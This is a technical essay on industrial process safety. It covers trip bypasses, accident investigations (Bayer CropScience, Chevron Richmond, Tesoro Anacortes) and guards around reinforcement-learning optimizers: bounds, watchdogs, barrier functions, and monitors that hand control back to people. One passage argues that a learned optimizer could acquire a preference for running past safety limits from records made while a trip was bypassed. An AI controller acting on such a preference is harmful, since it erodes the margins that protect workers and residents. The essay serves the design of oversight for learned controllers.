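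IEC 61511 requires owners to specify a maximum false-trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye, safety engineers often overlook this because they focus on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives formulas for false trips. Some designs also trip the plant when diagnostics detect a dangerous fault, and those faults then count toward s.

No voting arrangement prevents a real trip. When the column reaches 5.0 bar, three healthy transmitters all agree that it should shut down.

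### Evidence that trips lead to bypasses

An optimizer can indirectly lead to a weakened trip. It holds the column near the trip point, the column trips more often, the lost production becomes a problem for managers, and someone changes or disables the trip. Smaller margins should cause more trips, but plants have published no trip counts to confirm this. On the later steps, Ye writes that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the function, but offers no data.

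The most direct evidence comes from a report by the US offshore safety regulator (BSEE, 2025) on inspections of five production platforms, each with a different operator. Some operators had kept safety devices in bypass for long periods because, they said, weather, sea state and similar conditions caused nuisance trips and alarms. One platform operator allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours after only a conversation between a control room operator and the installation manager. This is testimony from the people involved, but five platforms are a small sample, and BSEE did not report how often the devices had tripped.

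The inspectors also found bypasses that disabled more protection than the work required. During a start-up, operators may need to disable a low-pressure trip because the equipment is not yet up to pressure. Many used a "maintenance bypass" on the transmitter instead, which disabled the high-pressure trip too. On one platform, a project team had changed the control logic to bypass whole groups of devices during construction. Nobody reversed the changes, and the platform went back into production with its entire safety system in bypass.

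In other accidents, people had bypassed safeguards to keep a process going, but the accounts don't show that frequent trips were the reason. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes a plant whose process material solidified if it stopped moving. Staff habitually disabled safeguards to maintain production. On the day of the accident, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and the relief valves were out of action because they had leaked after earlier openings.

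AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) describes a 2017 furnace fire at a refinery in the Netherlands. The company had programmed its low-flow bypass to end after five minutes but left the old manual switches in the field. Operators thought five minutes was too short and routinely used those switches. While the interlock was manually bypassed, flow through the furnace stopped and the burners kept firing. A tube ruptured, and more than 100 metric tons of flammable liquid escaped and burned. The refinery's technical staff later concluded that five minutes had been enough.

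None of these accounts describes a plant raising a trip setting or adding a delay to avoid lost production, so there is less evidence for those responses than for bypasses. Either change can be legitimate. If the column's pressure rises at 0.1 bar a minute after a loss of cooling, a ten-second delay lets it rise less than 0.02 bar further and may filter out electrical noise. Raising the setting from 5.0 to 5.3 bar lets the pressure climb for three more minutes and reduces the margin below the relief valve's opening pressure.

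### The Bayer CropScience explosion

An explosion in a pesticide unit at Institute, West Virginia, on August 28, 2008, shows how a bypass can become routine, although no optimizer was involved. This account follows the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

Bayer CropScience made the insecticide methomyl in the unit. A vessel called the residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl by decomposing it in hot solvent, a reaction that releases heat. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135°C before adding any methomyl. At that temperature, methomyl decomposed as it arrived and could not accumulate. One interlock kept the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough, and another kept it closed until the liquid was circulating.

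More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators had learned to bypass the temperature interlock and open the feed valve by hand when the solvent was five to ten degrees below the required temperature. This had worked on earlier start-ups because the reaction supplied the remaining heat. The 2005 hazard analysis team apparently did not know about the weak heater and assumed that the interlocks stayed active.

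In August 2008 the unit was restarting with a new control system and a new residue treater. Management had set no deadline, but methomyl stocks were falling and demand for the product made from it had risen. Supervisors at the site commonly left the system logged in under their passwords so that operators could bypass safety systems they found troublesome during start-up.

Upstream, two centrifuges were supposed to separate methomyl crystals from the solvent. A faulty relay shut them down whenever operators tried to run both, and high-level alarms also kept interrupting them. Operators thought the two problems were linked, so they bypassed the high-level trip. But the level really was high, and the solvent mixture was wrong. The methomyl had not crystallized and was flowing, still dissolved, to the residue treater. The liquid entering the treater contained up to about 40 percent methomyl,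 nearly twice the usual amount.

At about 4 a.m. an operator began feeding this liquid into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. The temperature interlock was in bypass, and programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass too. That evening the reaction heated the vessel while the heater's steam valve was closed. The temperature rose much as it would in a normal start-up, so the operator believed the heater was working. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. and killed two employees who had gone to find out why the pressure was rising. Eight other people received treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

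The relief system was inadequate because its designers had assumed that the interlocks would keep the methomyl concentration low. Bypassing the interlocks therefore also defeated the relief system, even though nobody had altered it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards.

The case is good evidence that production needs and troublesome equipment can make bypassing normal. It is weaker evidence that frequent trips can do so, since the most important bypass was made because of a weak heater. Only the centrifuges closely fit the pattern of frequent trips leading to bypasses.

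### What 44 hours of bypass does to the PFD

A trip has a PFD of 1 for as long as it is in bypass. If demands are equally likely at any hour, the yearly average is approximately:

PFD = λτ/2 + (hours in bypass)/8,760

| Bypass time a year | Added by the bypass | PFD of the column's trip | Safety integrity level (SIL) band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0048 | SIL 2 |
| 12 hours | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | SIL 2 |
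| 44 hours | 0.0050 | 0.0098 | SIL 2, barely |
| One week | 0.019 | 0.024 | SIL 1 |

On these illustrative figures, 44 hours of bypass a year, or about 50 minutes a week, doubles the PFD. Two more hours a year would take the trip out of the SIL 2 band. With 0.1 demands a year and the relief valve as the only other layer, this much bypass would raise the rupture frequency from 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, just below the target of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

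The assumption about timing is the weak point in this calculation. If operators bypass the trip because the column keeps tripping on hot afternoons, the bypassed hours are also the hours when demands are most likely. Suppose one demand in ten falls within those 44 hours. The trip then fails on about 10 percent of demands, which is too many even for SIL 1, and ruptures become ten times as frequent as the target allows. A record of only the total hours in bypass would not show this.

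### What an optimizer can learn from a bypassed trip

High pressure sometimes leads to a shutdown when the trip is active, and a learning algorithm counts the lost production against high pressure. While the trip is bypassed, the column can go past 5.0 bar and keep making product, so such pressures appear in the records as both reachable and profitable.

Suppose that running at 4.9 bar earns $40 an hour more than running at 4.5 bar but has a one in 1,000 chance each hour of causing a trip that costs $100,000. Trips at 4.9 bar would then cost an average of $100 an hour, so the optimizer should learn to stay at 4.5. But it has rarely run at 4.9 bar, and 80 percent of its records at that pressure come from hours when the trip was bypassed. In those records, trips seem to cost only $20 an hour, so 4.9 bar looks $20 an hour better than 4.5.

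The optimizer keeps this preference after technicians restore the trip. It moves the column to 4.9 bar, which loses $60 an hour and causes about nine trips a year. Those trips give people a new reason to bypass the function, and further bypasses would add more misleading records.

This is an inference from how such algorithms learn, and no documented plant case supports it. It also depends on the design. An optimizer with fixed parameters learns nothing during a bypass, but it can acquire the same preference later if engineers retrain it on the plant's records. A fixed pressure limit of 4.6 bar would keep the preference from having any effect until someone raised the limit. An optimizer trained only on a simulator in which the trip always works would not acquire the preference.

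In the closest observed parallel, human operators at Institute had learned from earlier start-ups with safeguards bypassed that they could feed the residue treater before it was fully hot. That was true at the concentrations they had encountered, but their experience misled them when the concentration was much higher.

Engineers can keep misleading records out of the training data by excluding the hours when a safety system was bypassed, if they know which hours those were. BSEE found platforms where staff had not adequately documented bypasses and where the data historians were not working. Engineers at such a plant could not reliably identify which records to exclude.

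### What IEC 61511 requires during a bypass

IEC 61511 permits bypasses but sets conditions for them. Two sources quote the main clauses: the trade website Instrumentation Tools and Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the supplier Schneider Electric.

Every bypass must be authorized, visible to operators and logged (clause 16.2.7). Keys or passwords, backed by effective management, must prevent unauthorized use (11.7.2.3). A supervisor's password left logged in, as at Institute, defeats this requirement. Operators must know the maximum time a bypass may last (16.2.3). The standard only suggests that the system enforce time limits automatically, and the Dutch fire shows that a timer achieves little if an untimed switch remains. Alarms and manual shutdown should stay available throughout (11.7.3.2).

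Under clause 16.2.4, the most demanding condition, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has determined that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. On the column, an operator with no other duties could watch a separate pressure reading and shut the steam valve by hand if the pressure rose. If that operator failed one time in ten, 44 hours of bypass would add 0.0005 to the PFD instead of 0.005. The owners could not also count that operator's response to the high-pressure alarm as a separate layer of protection.

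The standard also requires procedures that identify changes elsewhere in the plant that affect the safety system, and gives redesign of the basic process control system (BPCS) as an example (5.2.6.2.5). Adding an optimizer that moves the column closer to its trip point seems to be such a change. The resulting review would be a good time to decide what the optimizer should do during a bypass.

### A conservative mode for the optimizer

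A practical rule is to switch any optimizer that can influence a hazard to a conservative mode whenever a trip for that hazard is in bypass. For the column, this mode could have a fixed steam limit well below the usual maximum, a pressure limit of 4.2 bar and no learning from the data. Clause 16.2.3 of IEC 61511 requires operating limits during a bypass, including limits on process parameters. The standard does not mention optimizers, but this mode would be one way to enforce those limits. Plants can build the mode from the fallback modes they use when an optimizer fails.

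The optimizer should switch out of normal operation automatically when a trip is bypassed. The safety system can send its bypass status to the BPCS over a read-only link, and if that signal is lost, the optimizer should behave as if the trip were in bypass. It should return to normal only after someone has confirmed that the trip is working again. The plant should also record the time in bypass so that engineers can exclude those hours from later training.

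A status signal cannot show every bypass. It might miss a manual switch in the field, a wire jumper or an edit to the trip logic like the one on the offshore platform. For bypasses the signal would miss, the bypass permit should require someone to put the optimizer in conservative mode by hand before work starts.

Conservative mode costs money, which gives people a reason not to declare a bypass. In the illustrative figures, losing $40 an hour for 44 hours a year would come to $1,760, far less than the $100,000 cost of one trip. The rule also removes one motive for bypassing, since the column can no longer run harder while its trip is disabled. If bypass requests still increase after the optimizer starts, the owners should check whether the trips that prompted them were real and, if so, widen the margin.

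## Limits and fallback controllers placed around the optimizer

The limits and fallback settings used in conservative mode are also useful when the trip is working, because the optimizer can still make bad choices. Plants put them in the control layer, where they act before the pressure reaches the alarm or trip point. The learning algorithm at Yokkaichi had protections of this kind.

A trained optimizer still needs these guards. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, while standard constrained learning methods mainly keep violations low on average.

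### Bounds, input checks and a watchdog

Suppose the example column's optimizer sets the feed rate and the reboiler duty, given here as the tons of vapor the reboiler makes per hour. Engineers could program four guards into the controller that receives these setpoints. All the settings are illustrative.

| Guard | Setting | A problem it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint bounds | Feed of 80 to 120 tons an hour, reboiler duty of 40 to 90 | Two values that are acceptable separately but not together |
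| Rate-of-change limit | Reboiler duty rises by at most 1 ton an hour each minute and falls by at most 2 | A slow drift in the wrong direction |
| Input check | Rejects a pressure reading that is out of range or has not changed for 10 minutes | A reading that is 0.5 bar low |
| Watchdog | Acts if the optimizer sends no fresh signal for 60 seconds | An optimizer that is running normally but choosing badly |

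When an input check fails or the watchdog acts, the plant returns to its previous controller. These guards should run in the basic process control system (BPCS), not on the optimizer's server, so that one crash cannot stop both the optimizer and its guards.

Returning control to the previous controller may not be enough. The column's pressure controller adjusts only the cooling. If the optimizer has already brought the condenser to full capacity, handing back control with the feed and steam unchanged will not lower the pressure. The fallback must also restore lower setpoints, such as 100 tons of feed and a reboiler duty of 75. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that an action is safe only if the fallback controller can still handle every state the action might lead to.

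### Feed and reboiler duty that are too high together

Suppose 30 percent of the column's feed turns to vapor as it enters, and the condenser can handle 115 tons of vapor an hour on a hot day. Every combination in this illustrative table is within the setpoint bounds.

| Feed (tons an hour) | Reboiler duty (tons an hour) | Vapor reaching the condenser (tons an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 76 |
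| 80 | 90 | 114 |
| 120 | 90 | 126 |

The last combination produces 11 tons an hour more vapor than the condenser can condense. In the earlier examples, a complete loss of cooling raised the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute. If 110 tons an hour of uncondensed vapor has that effect, 11 tons raises it by 0.01 bar a minute, and the pressure climbs from 4.0 bar to the 5.0 bar trip point in 100 minutes. A real condenser removes somewhat more heat as the pressure rises, so the pressure might level off before reaching the trip point.

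A joint limit would prevent this by keeping the sum of the reboiler duty and 0.3 times the feed at or below 115. But the condenser's capacity falls in hot weather and as its tubes foul, so the plant would have to keep that limit up to date.

### The three architectures in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three ways to build protection around a learned component. Developers can combine them or use one alone.

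In the first, a monitor checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal state and switches to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor, which hands control back to the existing controller, works this way. Simple range checks are weak monitors when there are many measurements, because they seldom detect gaps in the training data. The column's records might include high feed in winter and low feed in summer, but no hot day with high feed. On such a day, every reading would be in its usual range, even though the combination was missing from the optimizer's training data. A statistical check on combinations of readings could detect it.

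In the second architecture, a supervisor restricts the component's outputs to a safe set. The joint limit on feed and reboiler duty is a simple example.

The third takes a vote among several learned models. Three models trained on the same plant records would probably have the same gaps, so TR 5469 suggests separate development teams, training data, hardware and sensors. This seems least suitable for the column, which has only one operating history. Disagreement among the models could still warn operators that conditions were unfamiliar.

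### How a barrier function accounts for dynamics

TR 5469 warns that output bounds alone are usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics. The danger depends on the state of the plant, which takes time to respond to the controller.

Suppose one of the column's cooling pumps stops while the feed and reboiler duty are both at their upper bounds. The condenser can now handle only 82 of the 126 tons of vapor produced each hour, leaving an excess of 44 tons an hour. Under the rate limit, a guard can cut the reboiler duty by 2 tons an hour each minute, so it needs 22 minutes to remove the excess. The pressure rises another 0.44 bar in that time. If the guard starts cutting only at 4.6 bar, the pressure passes the trip point.

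A barrier function includes this further rise in the limit. Write p for the pressure and e for the excess vapor. Removing the excess takes e/2 minutes, during which it averages e/2 and raises the pressure by e/2 divided by 1,100 bar each minute. The further rise is therefore e²/4,400, and the barrier function for a ceiling of 4.6 bar is:

h = 4.6 − p − e²/4,400

When there is no excess, the last term is zero. If h is zero or more and no more cooling is lost, the guard can keep the pressure at or below 4.6 bar. Engineers call the states where h is zero or more an invariant set, because a column that starts inside the set can always stay there.

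The guard also limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Far from the edge of the set, this allows almost any move. At the edge, it allows no further decline. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard filter, which makes the smallest change to a proposed action that satisfies this condition. For the column, the condition limits u, the change in excess vapor each minute:

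u ≤ −2 + 2,200αh/e

The table uses an α of 0.1 per minute. In each case, the optimizer proposes to raise the reboiler duty by 1 ton an hour each minute.

| Pressure | Excess vapor (tons an hour) | h | Upper limit on u | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 bar | 11 | 0.47 | +7.5 | Accepts the proposal |
| 4.5 bar | 11 | 0.07 | −0.55 | Cuts the duty slowly |
| 4.1 bar | 44 | 0.06 | −1.7 | Cuts the duty almost as fast as it can |

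The pressure is the same in the first and last rows, so a limit on pressure alone would treat them alike. With the 11-ton excess in the hot-day example, the guard would start cutting at about 4.47 bar, long before the trip had to act.

The guard can still fail to hold its ceiling. If the pump stopped at 4.3 bar, h would drop to −0.14 and the pressure would peak at 4.74 bar. After a complete loss of cooling at both upper bounds, the guard's slow cut would let the pressure rise by 3.6 bar, so the column would need the trip, which closes the steam valve at once. Letting the guard cut the duty by 10 tons an hour each minute would reduce the rise after the pump stop from 0.44 bar to 0.09, so a strict rate limit makes more sense for increases in steam than for decreases.

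TR 5469 notes that these safe sets are typically conservative and do not steer a plant back toward safer conditions. It suggests using the barrier function to detect when to switch to a conventional controller. For example, the column could return to its fallback setpoints whenever h fell below 0.1.

### Errors in the model behind the barrier

The column's barrier function depends on a simple model of how vapor changes the pressure. A learned model can fail badly in this role. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026) built filters for simulated robots from recordings of one controller, with a margin meant to cover the model's error 95 percent of the time. With newly trained controllers, the margin covered the error as little as 3 percent of the time.

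The recorded controller had nearly always given the same command in the same situation, so the model could not separate the effect of the command from the effect of the situation. For one drone, the model predicted the opposite of the true effect for one of the four motors. Adding deliberate variation to the recorded commands restored coverage to between 88 and 96 percent on the drone tasks.

Plant records have the same weakness. If operators always cut the steam in hot weather, the records contain little data on high steam flow on hot days. The column's engineers would need to make small test changes under safe conditions, or use a heat balance that does not depend on how operators behaved.

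A filter also protects only the limits that engineers build into it, so a barrier on pressure does not limit the liquid level. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that these filters can make a system oscillate or settle at an unwanted operating point. On the column, the filter might repeatedly cut the steam and the optimizer raise it again.

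### Flehmig and Lundteigen's extension

In the first architecture, a single supervisory component both detects problems and switches to the backup. Flehmig and Lundteigen, with a colleague, separated these tasks in a 2024 extension, which Myklebust and colleagues include in their slides. A monitoring component tracks the AI's inputs, internal workings and outputs, and a human supervisor uses its findings to decide whether to fall back to conventional control. The extension also adds an updating component, which retrains and retests the model offline at the supervisor's request. On the column, this would comply with the rule that an optimizer at usage level C may learn only offline.

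*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) divides monitoring into two layers. The first flags unfamiliar inputs. An AI may still respond well to these, so the second shows how it arrived at its output. Such an explanation could have helped the operators at Yokkaichi, who could not tell whether the algorithm's unusual valve moves were mistakes.

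The watchdog, the input checks and the barrier function should switch the column to the fallback automatically, because an operator may have only two minutes between the alarm and the trip. The human supervisor can better judge slower problems, such as a gradual decline in the optimizer's performance.

The proposal has been only partly tested. In a hydrogen study, Flehmig and colleagues designed a system along these lines and tested its prediction models on leak experiments held out of the training data. The average error in hydrogen concentration was about 1.8 percentage points when the forecasting model was given the true leak rate, and 2.5 when the system had to estimate it. The system underestimated the largest leaks, for which it had little training data. A good monitor should flag those cases, but the team had not yet built the monitor or the input guard, and it left updating out of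 the study. Nobody yet knows how often such a monitor would miss a bad output or raise a false alarm.

### Credit for guards in the control system

A team doing a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can account for a guard in the basic process control system (BPCS) in one of two ways. It can count only the excursions that the guard fails to stop as initiating events, at a frequency no lower than IEC 61511 allows. Or it can credit the guard as a separate layer, provided the guard shares no controller or transmitter with the optimizer. Under the limits on BPCS credit, the team then credits the guard instead of the alarm, for a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10.

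Suppose an unguarded optimizer would cause one excursion a year. With only the trip and the relief valve to stop them, these excursions would cause 5 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year, five times the column's target. A guard credited with a tenfold reduction would bring this down to 5 × 10⁻⁶. But if other causes of rupture left room for only 2 × 10⁻⁶, the guard would need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.04. A BPCS layer may not claim a PFD that low, so the owners would have to build the guard outside the BPCS, as a safety instrumented function (SIF) at safety integrity level (SIL) 1.

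Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply similar reasoning to learned components that have a safety role. If a monitor is independent enough, developers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor must then meet the SIL originally assigned to that component. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the same division in aircraft, where a simple monitor can meet the strictest requirements and the complex function it watches can meet easier ones. The column's optimizer has no assigned SIL, so the LOPA determines what its guard must achieve. The column's barrier function is short enough for an engineer to check by hand, but a neural network used as the monitor would raise the same problems as a learned trip.

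### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

An optimizer makes money partly by running the plant close to its limits, so strict guards could remove the reason for having one. TR 5469 acknowledges that simple output limits can leave a learned component merely imitating the limiter. To make separate bounds on feed and reboiler duty safe, the column's owners would have to cap the duty at 79 tons an hour, because the maximum feed already uses 36 of the 115 tons an hour that the condenser can handle. That cap would rule out a duty of 90 at low feed, even though the condenser can handle it.

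Limits that depend on the state of the plant reduce performance less than fixed limits do. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy trained with a safety filter can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limits, provided the filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of its largest possible safe set. In their simulations of robot cars, one filter prevented every violation, and cars trained with it performed at least as well as cars trained without it.

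The proof assumes a perfect filter, which no plant has. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports that a safeguard developed with Hitachi sometimes intervened when the AI could have finished safely, but that the lost productivity was acceptable. But on simulated walking and running robots, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that a margin large enough to pass their safety test removed most of the benefit.

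Jacobsen and Skogestad's simulation showed that the cost of safeguards on a distillation column depends on how close the column runs to capacity. The algorithm at Yokkaichi saved steam even with its safeguards in place. The objection to safeguards is therefore strongest for a plant that already runs near capacity and whose operators hope to gain a little more throughput.

Owners can also give the algorithm less to control. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) uses reinforcement learning only to tune a conventional operating recipe and its simple controllers. In a simulation of an industrial polymerization reactor, this method performed nearly as well as optimal control. On the example column, an algorithm could learn how much to lower the steam setpoint for each degree the cooling water warms, and engineers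 could check that number before using it.

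## Slow equipment damage that no trip detects

The guards around the example column's optimizer and the trip behind them respond only to the present state of the plant. If the pressure is below 5.0 bar, the trip leaves the steam valve open, regardless of how the column has been run over the past ten years. But steel can wear out under conditions that no guard or trip would prevent.

Corrosion thins the wall of a pipe or vessel. Creep slowly stretches hot metal under a steady load, and repeated changes in temperature or pressure cause fatigue cracks. In hydrogen attack, hydrogen enters hot steel and cracks it from inside. The damage depends on how long the equipment has operated under each set of conditions, which a single reading does not show.

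Suppose the column's shell would burst at 20 bar when new. Bursting pressure is roughly proportional to wall thickness, so a shell that had lost 80 percent of its wall over a wide area could burst at 4.0 bar, its ordinary operating pressure. The pressure would never reach the trip point, and the relief valve would stay shut, so a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) could not credit either as protection against this rupture. If the yearly chance of such a rupture were one in 10,000, the column's risk would be ten times its target, even with a perfectly reliable trip. These figures are illustrative.

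Engineers could program a safety system to add up exposure over the years, but an automatic shutdown would usually be the wrong response. Damage this slow leaves time for a planned repair, and a sudden stop and restart put extra stress on weakened metal.

### Integrity operating windows

Plants manage slow damage with integrity operating windows, which are limits on process conditions that keep corrosion, creep and other damage within the expected rate. The main guidance is RP 584, a recommended practice that the American Petroleum Institute (API) first published in 2014. The second edition, API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), explains how to develop the limits but does not list them for every type of unit.

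Specialists work out which kinds of damage could occur in a piece of equipment, given its material and the fluid inside it. For each kind, they identify the variables that control its rate, such as temperature or sulfur content. They then set limits on these variables, beyond which the damage would progress faster than the design or the inspection plan assumes. Inspectioneering's *Effective Implementation and Management of Integrity Operating Windows* (2018) stresses that this work needs information from the plant's inspection program and corrosion plans.

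RP 584 has three levels of limit, which the industry website Inspenet also describes. The temperatures in this table are illustrative and apply to a fired-heater tube designed to run at 600°C.

| Level | Limit on tube temperature | What exceeding it means | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 605°C | Long-term damage may be faster than planned | A specialist follows the trend and recalculates the tube's life |
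| Standard | 625°C for more than 24 hours | Damage speeds up, or a new kind of damage begins | Operators lower the temperature within a set time and tell the inspection team |
| Critical | 680°C | Serious damage could follow quickly | Operators cut the firing at once |

Equipment can operate outside its target range but within the more serious limits, where conditions can shorten its life without posing an immediate safety risk. According to Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024), operation in this zone may not need an immediate response but often needs close monitoring. A heater tube at 610°C would be in this zone and might not set off an alarm in the control room.

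### Ten degrees on a heater tube

The steam-heated column is too cool for creep to matter, so this example uses a fired heater elsewhere in the same plant. Engineers typically design refinery heater tubes made of a common chromium-molybdenum steel for 100,000 hours of service, or about 11 years. Their actual life may vary greatly with operating conditions, according to Rao, Singh and Bhattacharya (2024) in *Creep Damage Analysis of Delayed Coker Unit (DCU) Heater Tubes*.

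The Larson-Miller relation estimates how temperature changes that life:

L = T(20 + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the absolute temperature of the metal and t is the number of hours until it ruptures. L depends on the stress, so it stays the same if the load on the tube does not change. The constant is about 20 for carbon-manganese and low-alloy steels, according to TWI's *What is the Larson-Miller parameter?*.

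Suppose the tube would last 100,000 hours at 600°C, which is 873.15 kelvin. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so L is 873.15 × 25, or about 21,829. At 610°C:

log₁₀ t = 21,829/883.15 − 20 = 4.717, so t ≈ 52,000 hours

Raising the tube's temperature by ten degrees, little more than 1 percent on the absolute scale, cuts its life almost in half. The last column of this illustrative table shows the fraction of the tube's life used after 30,000 hours.

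| Tube temperature | Calculated life | Life used after 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 590°C | 195,000 hours | 15% |
| 600°C | 100,000 hours | 30% |
| 610°C | 52,000 hours | 58% |
| 620°C | 28,000 hours | more than all of it |

An average temperature can understate the damage, because an hour above the average uses up more of a tube's life than an hour below it saves. A tube that spent half its time at 590°C and half at 610°C would last about 82,000 hours, although its average temperature was 600°C.

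The tube can also get hotter while the process temperature stays the same. Deposits inside it insulate the metal from the fluid that cools it, so the heater has to burn more fuel to keep the fluid at its setpoint. *Creep life assessment of an overheated 9Cr-1Mo steel tube* (2010) examined tubes from a refinery's crude oil heater after 24 years of service at a nominal 650°C. One side had run hotter than that, and the study used a computer model to estimate how the temperature had risen as sediment built up. An optimizer that read only the fluid's temperature would miss this rise.

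### Sulfidation corrosion at Chevron Richmond

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated two refinery accidents in which slow damage led to a rupture. Neither involved a learned optimizer.

On August 6, 2012, a pipe carrying hot light gas oil away from a distillation column ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A vapor cloud engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All 19 survived, and six employees had minor injuries. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

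The cause was sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with iron and gradually thin the steel. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The section that failed contained 0.01 percent silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent and had thinned far less.

Chevron monitored the pipe's thickness at 19 points, but none were on the section that failed. Most measurements came from elbows and other fittings, where turbulence usually causes the fastest wear but the steel tends to contain more silicon. In 2002 an inspector had the section that later failed measured, and it had already lost about a third of its wall thickness. The result went into a note in the inspection database, and nobody measured that section again.

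Chevron's metallurgists recommended in 2009 that refineries inspect every component of such pipes, but Richmond did not do so for this one. In 2011, measurements suggested that the pipe would thin below its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before the next major shutdown, in 2016. Staff lowered the alert thickness to 0.10 inches, based on a strength calculation for one small component, and kept the pipe in service.

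The failed section may also have corroded faster in its last decade. The pipe was originally 0.322 inches thick and, if the section dated from the unit's construction in about 1976, had lost roughly 0.004 inches a year by 2002. At that rate, more than half the wall would have remained in 2012. Either the corrosion had accelerated or the wall was thinner somewhere other than where the contractors measured it. Chevron's corrosion manual warned that increases in temperature or sulfur content "can creep up over time and multiply corrosion rates". An optimizer that favored hotter operation, or cheaper crude oil with more sulfur, could cause such increases without triggering any alarm.

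API's published guidance on sulfidation stated that low-silicon pieces could corrode faster than their neighbors, but it did not require refineries to inspect every piece. CSB later reported the same kind of corrosion outside Richmond, in a pipe sample from Chevron's El Segundo refinery that had lost up to 60 percent of its wall thickness.

### Hydrogen attack at Tesoro Anacortes

On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. It released hot hydrogen and naphtha, which ignited and killed seven workers. The CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) attributes the rupture to high-temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen atoms had diffused into the carbon steel and reacted with its carbon to form methane. Methane molecules are too large to diffuse back out, so pressure built up inside the metal and opened tiny fissures, which joined into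 cracks. A matching exchanger that did not rupture had a crack that ran more than halfway around its shell and over a third of the way through the wall.

The exchanger failed while operating within its design limits. Its relief valve, set at 585 pounds per square inch, did not open because the pressure never rose that high. The valve worked correctly in a test afterward. The temperature also stayed below the design limit of 650°F. It had risen by about 75°F in three minutes while workers were bringing neighboring exchangers back into service, but earlier start-ups had produced similar increases.

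The exchanger had also apparently operated within a published limit. Refineries use the Nelson curves, which date from 1949, to judge whether a steel is at risk of hydrogen attack at a given temperature and hydrogen partial pressure (the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen). CSB used a computer model to estimate that the damaged steel had operated below the carbon steel curve, where hydrogen attack was not supposed to occur, and as much as 120°F below it in the coldest damaged area.

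These estimates depend on assumptions about deposits in the exchangers and cover only ten days of operation between 2007 and 2010. Conditions during the exchanger's first 35 years are much less certain. CSB's criticism of the curve is also based on at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which damage reportedly occurred below the curve. CSB recommended that refineries stop using carbon steel above 400°F where the hydrogen partial pressure exceeds 50 pounds per square inch.

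Tesoro did not know how hot the exchanger was because it had no temperature instruments between the exchangers. Specialists reviewing the damage risk relied mainly on design values, even though the equipment got hotter as deposits built up. The refinery's procedure required temperature records for equipment within 25°F of the curve, but staff could not tell whether the exchanger was that close without measuring its temperature. The reviews also wrongly recorded a protective stainless steel lining throughout the shell, when only the hottest section had one.

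CSB estimated that this lined section had at times operated above the curve. In its reply to public comments, CSB argued that if staff had measured the temperatures, they would have noticed this and probably acted. Inspection would have been less reliable, since early fissures are microscopic and even experts can miss them. Nobody ever inspected the exchanger for hydrogen attack. The refinery's hazard analysis teams assumed that corrosion leaks were "not credible" in equipment covered by its corrosion inspection program.

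An optimizer that used the Nelson curve as a constraint and the design temperature as its input would have treated this exchanger as safe. Detecting the hazard would have required both a better limit and a better temperature measurement.

### Why an optimizer uses up tube life

Companies faced pressure to run equipment near its damage limits before learned optimizers existed. A 1999 damage review at Anacortes noted that it was "economically attractive" to run equipment in many older units up to the hydrogen-attack limits. CSB also cites an API technical report warning that the Nelson curves were becoming less conservative as companies pushed equipment toward them for economic reasons.

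An optimizer can add to the pressure to run hot because its objective usually includes today's yield, energy and throughput but not tube life. If running the heater at 610°C is more profitable than at 600°C and the operating window permits both, the optimizer will choose 610°C. It may also stay there all year, whereas operators might have gone that high only occasionally. The margins operators leave for easier control also protect the equipment. When an optimizer removes such a margin, the plant may lose years of tube life without anyone having decided to accept that loss.

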